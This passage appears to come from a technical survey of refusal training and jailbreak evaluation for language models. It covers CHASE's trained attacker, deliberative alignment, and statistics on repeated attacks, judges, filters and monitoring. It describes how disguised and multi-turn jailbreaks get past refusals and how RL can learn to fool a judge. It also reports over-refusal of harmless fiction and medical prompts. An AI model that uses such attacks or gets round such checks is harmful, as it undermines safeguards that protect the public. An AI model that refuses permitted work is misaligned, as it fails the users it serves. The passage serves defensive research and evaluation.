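*CHASE*, from researchers at the University of New South Wales, puts RL first. The defender model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through ordinary safety training, so the two new stages extend its existing ability to refuse.

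The researchers first used GRPO to train an attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, to rewrite 1,000 harmful requests. Its instructions contained no examples of attacks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal, and one for how well that answer served the original request. Rewriting a request for theft instructions as one for a harmless detective story therefore received almost no reward.

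The defender then trained with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 of the attacker's successful rewrites. It wrote six answers to each prompt and received the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer complies}\\ 0.55+0.45\,Q & \text{if it refuses}\end{cases}$$

$Q$ runs from 0 to 1. It depends mostly on the quality of the refusal and partly on whether it points the user toward something safe and useful. Even a curt refusal scores much higher than compliance.

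The bonus for quality matters, though, only when the model refuses the same prompt at least twice. If one of six answers is a refusal and the other five score 0, the refusal's advantage is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, whether it scored 0.55 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the score.

After GRPO, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0%. The 0% is a little misleading because the researchers had chosen only rewrites that the untrained model failed to refuse. It would probably have refused a few of them on a second try.

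For the SFT stage, the researchers sampled answers with more randomness than usual and kept the best refusals, with another model filling any gaps. The training data had three equal parts:

- refusals of the rewritten requests
- the defender's own refusals of plain harmful requests
- helpful answers to ordinary questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset

(The paper also describes the mix as having equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which three equal parts would not give.) The defender was trained on this data in a single pass.

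#### Whether the second stage was necessary

The researchers attribute the inconsistent refusals after GRPO to tied scores. SFT avoids this problem because it raises the probability of the chosen refusal regardless of the model's other answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the 48% refusal rate doesn't fit it very well. If the defender refused each rewrite 48% of the time, a group of six answers would contain both refusals and compliance 97% of the time, which is close to ideal for GRPO. Ties could still be the problem if the defender always refused some rewrites and never refused others. But the GRPO stage may also have been too short, or its learning rate too low. It made only two passes, at a quarter of the SFT learning rate, and the paper doesn't compare it with a longer run.

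The paper also gives no refusal rate on the same rewrites after SFT, and doesn't test either stage alone against new attacks. So the claim that copying made the refusals reliable rests on the results of the whole process. The researchers also aren't quite right that disguised requests have no refusals to copy until RL finds them, because Jiang and colleagues paired each disguised request in WildJailbreak with the refusal written for its plain version.

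#### Results on new attacks

The tests used 100 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 100 from JailbreakBench, with five kinds of attack that the defender hadn't trained on. These were PAIR; TAP, which works similarly; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation; an attack that uses persuasion; and one that translates the request into languages with little training data.

The scores come from StrongREJECT's grading method. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they are, so lower is better. The table averages scores across the two sets of requests and includes a control in which the researchers kept both stages but replaced the attacker's rewrites with prompts from PAIR.

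| Attack | Before training | Control trained on PAIR | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

One round reduced the average score by 43%, and three rounds of attack and defence reduced it by 76%. The control used the same training stages with PAIR's prompts, and it worked very well against PAIR but hardly at all against persuasion or TAP. The choice of attack prompts can therefore determine which attacks a combined process protects against.

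The gains against PAIR itself are weaker than the score suggests. After one round, the defender's refusal rate rose from 8% to 15% on attacks based on BeaverTails and stayed at 11% on those based on JailbreakBench. Its score fell mainly because its harmful answers became less specific and convincing. After three rounds, it refused a little under half of these attacks. The JailbreakBench results may also be less independent than the paper suggests, because its training details list that dataset among the attacker's sources.

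#### False refusals

The paper's headline figure for false refusals is 0%, measured on 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless SFT data. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the defender complied with only 44.4%. The paper gives no matching figure for the untrained model, but Kim and Kim measured about 85%, as did Paulus and colleagues, both using other judges. Even allowing for the different judges, the drop in compliance is probably large.

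The defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures and 76% of requests for definitions, but only 16% of questions about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of harmless requests set in contexts such as games. The researchers defend these refusals as a reasonable trade-off because attackers often use fiction and role play. But a model that refuses most requests involving fiction has learned to recognise fictional framing rather than harm, which is the same shortcut that adversarial prompts were meant to remove.

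The data mix is a likely cause. The GRPO stage had no harmless prompts and the SFT stage had only ordinary ones, so the defender was never trained on harmless prompts disguised to look like attacks. The same omission caused false refusals in the WildJailbreak experiments. CHASE excluded harmless prompts from RL because the model already answered them well, so their scores would hardly vary. That is a poor reason to exclude them, because it holds only at the start of training. If the model began refusing harmless requests, the scores would start to vary, and GRPO would push it back toward answering.

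General answer quality also fell, with the defender's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, dropping from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the loss was in mathematics, science and the humanities. The researchers had expected that freezing the original parameters would prevent this kind of forgetting. Freezing them lets a developer recover the old abilities by removing the added parameters, but those parameters still change the answers while they are in use. The paper reports false refusals and answer quality only for the first round, so both are unknown for the much safer third round.

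### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI uses the more common order. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, starting with a model trained to be helpful but without any safety data.

To make demonstrations, OpenAI put the relevant part of its written safety policy in front of each prompt. For the request about stealing wallets, that would be the policy on helping with crime. The model used this text to reason about the request and then answered. A second model, also given the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompts and ran SFT on the reasoning and answers that remained, so the model had to learn to recall the policy by itself.

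In the RL stage, the model wrote new answers, and the policy-aware model that had filtered the demonstrations helped score those answers. Neither stage needed people to write or label answers.

Like Lee and colleagues' instruction to refuse, the policy text makes good answers common while the developer collects them. The same model selects the demonstrations and scores the RL answers, so a mistake in how it interprets the policy would affect both stages.

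OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while also doing well on XSTest's harmless prompts. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much SFT or RL contributed. OpenAI kept the same two stages, SFT and RL, for GPT-5's safe completions, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

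Later researchers have changed the balance between the stages. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) applies RL to the model's own reasoning and filters data using example cases instead of a fixed list of rules. It reports better safety on three sets of harmful requests and fewer false refusals on XSTest. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has a stronger reasoning model write the demonstrations for a weaker one. It traces unsafe behaviour in the trained weaker model back to that model's base version, so SFT on good reasoning evidently doesn't erase everything the model could do before.

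### Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot also ran SFT before RL for Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters released in 2025. For safety, people wrote starting prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model rewrote them repeatedly, using disguises such as role play and academic discussion. A target model answered, and a judge model marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

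Moonshot describes this safety training in only a few sentences. The company doesn't give the number of prompts, state whether the attack model learned during training, or mention harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. That is too little detail to reproduce the training or to tell which part of it made the model safer.

Moonshot explains its general RL training in more detail, including several choices that deal with the transition from SFT to RL. For mathematics and science, it chose problems that the SFT model could solve only some of the time. It sampled answers with more randomness early in training to keep them varied, then reduced the randomness later. It also kept training on some demonstrations during RL, using an added loss term that rewards the model for predicting hand-picked examples. Self-RedTeam's extra SFT data serves a similar purpose, so the two stages sometimes overlap.

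In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K2 safely handled all of the plain requests about crime, 58% when an attacker kept revising the request, and 56% when the attacker built up to it over several messages. DeepSeek-V3 safely handled 21% and 32% under those two attacks, respectively. There were only a few prompts for each type of crime, and the tests did not measure false refusals.

According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, agencies that evaluated Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. K3 may have had different safety training, so we can't judge the method used for K2 by this result. But Moonshot has released K3's weights, so people can run the model without external filters, and its safety then depends heavily on its training.

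### Beneficial behaviour as a small part of RL

Training on how to handle difficult requests can also be a small part of a much larger RL run. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of the usual RL data with conversations that reward 15 "beneficial traits", such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about serious risks. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute, on only the usual data.

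A language model wrote the conversations, which cover 12 domains including health, law and education. Each comes with criteria for a good response. The researchers aimed for situations with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither general helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model got significantly worse on three. It didn't lose ability in science, mathematics or programming.

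Two further versions tested whether the behaviour carried over to new domains. One was trained only on the health conversations and improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%. The other was trained without the health and science conversations and still gave better answers on health and mental health. A small amount of data can therefore have wide effects, although 5% of a large company's RL run may still be a lot of conversations.

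Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control that separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward, which most of the work on refusals doesn't do. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the original model improved significantly on seven. So the prompts alone weren't enough, at least within RL. The researchers didn't train a model to copy good answers to the same conversations, so the study doesn't show whether SFT would have produced the same gains.

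#### What happened to refusals

Across the alignment tests, the share of answers that a classifier marked as full or partial refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Some of these tests involve requests that a model should refuse, so part of the rise may be an improvement. But refusals also rose from 0.7% to 8.5% on medical questions and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The rate in everyday conversations is still low, but operators of a service with many users would notice the increase.

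The researchers checked whether refusals explained the gains by comparing the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that refusals don't account for the improvement.

That is right for the average, but the gains were uneven across the 20 tests. The average gain was 0.20 on the seven tests that measure the same traits as the training data, and 0.06 on the other 13. On the test for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, refusals rose by 10 percentage points and the gain among answered prompts was only 0.002. The comparison may also favour the trained model slightly, because it excludes any prompt that this model refused, including ones it might have answered badly.

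The study doesn't report both how often disguised harmful requests succeed and how often the models refuse similar harmless ones. Its closest evidence on adversarial prompts comes from telling the models to give bad medical advice, which lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to be careful and helpful, so the training hadn't simply made the trained model ignore instructions.

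Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice to test how well their good behaviour lasted. On three broader alignment tests, scores fell by an average of 0.10 for the trained model and 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through RL. They suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out good behaviour only shallowly, while RL makes it harder to remove. If so, this is a strong reason to finish with RL. But the comparison model had no RL, so, as they point out, a large amount of ordinary RL might have the same effect.

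## Testing whether the training worked

A low attack success rate (ASR) on one set of harmful prompts is weak evidence that refusal training worked. The model may recognize harmful requests only when they use the disguises in that set, may now refuse almost everything, or may give kinds of harmful answers that the judge model misses. A good test can expose all three problems, whichever training method the developer used. Tests of released products are harder to interpret because a filter outside the model may be producing the refusals.

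### A procedure that either method could fail

To compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example refusals with reinforcement learning (RL) on adversarial prompts, a developer should train both versions from the same starting model and test that model too. Before training begins, the developer should set aside the test prompts and decide which results would count as failure.

| Test | Result that would count as failure |
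|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | The model still complies with more than a few percent |
| Attack families kept out of training | The ASR is far higher than on the families used in training |
| Adaptive attacks | The ASR climbs steeply as the attacker gets more attempts |
| Conversations over several messages | The model refuses at first and helps later |
| Harmless look-alikes, plain and disguised | The model refuses more of them than it did before training |
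| General ability | Scores for knowledge, instruction following or answer quality fall |

Models trained with the two methods are likely to fail different tests. Models that copied refusals of direct harmful requests did well on such requests but badly on disguised ones. Models rewarded only for safe answers to harmful prompts, as in the early TARS runs, began refusing harmless questions. Those models would still have ranked near the top on a test with only harmful prompts.

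An attack family is a group of attacks that share a tactic, such as fiction or translation. The developer has to keep whole families out of training, because holding back a random tenth of the prompts leaves the same tactics in both the training and test sets. The model trained on WildJailbreak's full mix resisted familiar tactics much better than jailbreaks from other sources. The developer also needs to do the usual check that the held-out prompts haven't leaked into the training data.

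The developer has to run an adaptive attack from scratch against each version. Prompts saved from an attack on the SFT version were selected because they beat that version, so reusing them on both would favour the RL version. The developer should allow the same number of attempts against each version and report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Adaptive attacks have succeeded against defences that looked strong on fixed tests, as a fresh Rainbow Teaming search did against a retrained Llama 2 model.

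In conversations, the judge has to read every message, because harmful content may be spread over several answers that each seem harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks. This separation makes sense because Self-RedTeam's models did much worse on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts, and an average would have hidden that.

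The number of prompts limits how small a difference the test can detect. If the SFT version complies with 10% of 400 harmful prompts and the RL version with 6%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{400}+\frac{0.06\times0.94}{400}}\approx 3.7\text{ percentage points}$$

The four-point gap is therefore only just larger than chance in the choice of prompts would explain. AdvGRPO's ASR varied by more than four points with the random seed alone, so the developer should also train each version several times.

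### What the common benchmarks measure

Four public benchmarks cover parts of this procedure. *HarmBench* (2024) measures whether a model refuses harmful requests under attack. Its developers wanted a common standard for comparing attacks and defences, and first ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) explains that the requests are sorted by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form, such as plain requests or ones that place the harmful aim in a realistic context.

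Two HarmBench scores may come from quite different tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry describes results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that sends models 400 requests directly and grades the answers with its own classifier. The original evaluation wraps the requests in attacks and uses a different classifier, so HELM's version covers only the first test in the table above. The lab also lists the benchmark as saturated, which generally means that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

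*WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardTest to measure how well classifiers used as judges recognise harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, with an emphasis on difficult adversarial prompts. Liu and colleagues, among others, reuse its prompts to test chat models, which write new answers for a judge to label. Because the test contains both plain and disguised prompts, researchers should report results for each type separately.

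*XSTest* (2023) measures how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which its developers attribute to oversensitivity to certain words. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are harmless. The other 200, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry calls unsafe lookalikes, catch models that avoid false refusals by complying with everything. The lab lists XSTest, too, as saturated. Some failures on it don't look like refusals. A version of Llama 2 called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and didn't answer them. A search for apologies would probably miss such replies.

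*OR-Bench* (2024) also measures false refusals, but it generates its prompts automatically, so it can produce them in large numbers. It counts a refusal as an error whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible. Its examples include the shop owner's question about shoplifting from OpenAI's Model Spec. Automatic generation makes it easy to write new prompts that no model has trained on, but someone still has to check that they are harmless.

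None of the four tests whether a model keeps resisting harmful requests over a long conversation. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from an industry consortium, lists the same gap among its own benchmark's limitations, along with artificial prompts, judge errors and answers that vary when the same prompt is repeated. An earlier version, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, states that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness.

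### Why the test needs a different judge

Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that a judge catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured ASR is then

$$\text{measured}=s\times\text{true}+f\times(1-\text{true})$$

If $s$ and $f$ stayed the same throughout training, the judge's errors would distort the results before and after training in a similar way. But RL can lower $s$, because the model can learn to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

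Suppose the true ASR is 40% before training and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, with no false alarms, so the measured ASR is 36%. Training halves the true ASR to 20%, but the judge now catches only 30% of harmful answers, so the measured ASR falls to 6%. A second judge that still catches 90% would measure 18%. The training did help, but much less than the first judge's results suggest.

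SFT has a weaker version of this problem if a judge selected the demonstrations, because the model then copies any harmful answers the judge missed. Unlike RL, SFT doesn't search for new answers that the judge would miss.

A different judge won't help if it makes the same errors, which is more likely when both judges were trained on similar data. The developer should have people label a sample of the answers, including some that both judges passed. *WildGuard* warns that its classifier sometimes makes mistakes. The developer should also use the same test judge for every version, since different research groups reported XSTest scores 13 points apart for the same Self-RedTeam model.

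### What no failures in 400 prompts means

A model that gives no harmful answers to 400 harmful prompts can still have a failure rate well above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{400}$. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{400}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/400}\approx\frac{3}{400}=0.75\%$$

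This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a rate of 0.75%, a million harmful requests of the same kind would produce 7,500 harmful answers. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The rule holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.75% to about 0.94%. The test prompts must also be a random sample of the requests the developer cares about, so the rule gives no limit for attackers who look for gaps.

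The assumption of independence often fails as well. Suppose the 400 prompts are really 40 requests about different crimes, each written in 10 ways. If the model always handles all 10 versions of a request alike, the test contains only 40 independent prompts, and the limit is about 7.5%. Usually the versions are similar without being identical in effect. A standard approximation for groups of $m$ prompts whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ is

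$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 10 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 prompts provide about as much information as 73 independent prompts, and the limit is about 4.1%. A test set built by rewriting a few requests many times can therefore look much more reassuring than it is.

### Attackers who keep trying

Most of the ASRs in the training experiments count one answer per prompt, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

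$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 87\%$$

A model with a 2% ASR may thus offer little protection against someone patient, or someone with a script.

How much the single-attempt figure understates the risk depends on whether the attempts really are independent. An average of 2% can come about in several ways:

| How the 2% arises | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds on 2% of attempts | 87% |
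| A tenth of requests succeed on 20% of attempts, the rest never | 10% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2% |

If the model's answer depends entirely on the request, repeating the request gets the same answer. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Suppose exactly one of 50 tactics works on each request. A tactic chosen at random has a 2% chance of success, but an attacker who tries a new one each time will succeed within 50 attempts.

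Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested how models respond to harmful requests from real conversations. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 such requests from 180,000 conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models. The models worked as agents, with tools, in a sandbox cut off from the internet. On average, they complied in about 15% of runs, and 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five runs. That share would have been 56% if every run had been independent with a 15% chance of success.

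Part of that gap comes from averaging over models of very different quality, so it helps to look at a single model. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, and it complied with 68.3% of requests at least once in five runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 95%. Repeating a request therefore helps the attacker a lot, but less than the simple formula predicts, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Arena's runs only repeated the same request, and an attacker who reworded it after each refusal might do better.

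Arena also found that models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for models that began with text. This resembles the earlier finding that refusals depend on an answer's first few words, but it doesn't show that starting with a tool causes compliance, since a model that is going to comply has more reason to start with one. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had taken an action, and a judge that reads only the final message would count those cases as safe.

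### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which independently compares AI models, introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score. It launched the index with a leaderboard of 56 models. Four of the index's five parts (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) are based on public evaluations. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests that use common adversarial techniques.

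The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. The refusal rate has more weight because the index covers severe harms. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so, like the pickpocket question, they test whether the model can tell the two apart.

Suppose the mean is an ordinary average with invented weights that count refusals twice as much as answers. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7. A model that refuses 90% and answers 86% would get the same score, although it has five times as many safety failures and less than half as many false refusals. A model that refused everything would still score 66.7. Anyone choosing between two models should therefore look at both rates as well as the score.

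The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This is a reasonable start, because judges and companies can agree on the correct behaviour. But it excludes many of the borderline requests for which the design of the reward matters most, so a model could do well on the index and still handle those requests badly. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks.

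### Other results on released models

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in 2026. Each chatbot first refused to help the testers plan an attack, then gave them information that the GAO judged viable for planning one. Four tests across two scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show why a test should continue after the first refusal, since all four chatbots would have passed if the testers had stopped there.

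Larger tests find big differences between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often one jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so they don't end up in training data. Attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and about 12 on the second.

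Testers can also measure how much an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried to find the price of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is a useful measure because it reflects both the number of attempts and the skill they require, though attacks will get cheaper as attackers find better methods.

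### Filters and monitoring outside the model

No refusal training has brought the failure rate to zero, so developers add protections around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can intervene.

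EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed OpenAI that isolated computing environments couldn't contain highly capable models by themselves. The incident was a failure of isolation rather than of refusal training, but the argument for using several layers of safeguards is the same.

According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on three safeguards for released models: the model's own training, classifiers that block misuse, and investigations afterwards. AI agents and people look for users seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI also reserves some advanced abilities for vetted experts.

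Adding a filter and monitoring can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the model complies with 2% of attempts and a filter misses 10% of the harmful answers. If the model and filter fail independently, 0.2% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 87% to 18%. If monitoring also leads the company to suspend the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. An attacker can open new accounts, which is one reason to investigate activity across accounts.

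These figures also assume that the model and the filter fail independently. If the same disguise gets a harmful request past both, the filter adds no protection against that disguise. Filters also block some harmless requests. If the model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the filter independently blocks 2%, about 7% are turned down in total.

Filters make it harder to tell whether refusal training worked, because the tester may see only that the product refused. For example, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request. But an early version with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models tested in this way had refused all of them.

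In some of the remaining cases, the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the immediate risk but points out that the same help could work with a dangerous input. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests with the classifiers off. Testing only the full product, with the classifiers on, would have given a perfect score both before and after the update.

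The missing refusals still mattered, because attackers may get past the classifiers and companies sometimes switch them off for trusted users. People who run an open-weight model themselves may have no filter.

The Safety Index also makes it hard to separate the effect of refusal training from that of filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This serves the index's purpose of reflecting what a determined attacker would face, but a closed model may score higher than an open one because of better refusal training, a filter or both. When a product fails a test, as in the GAO's investigation, both the model and any filters have failed. If it passes, the tester needs access to the model without its filters to find out whether the training was the reason.
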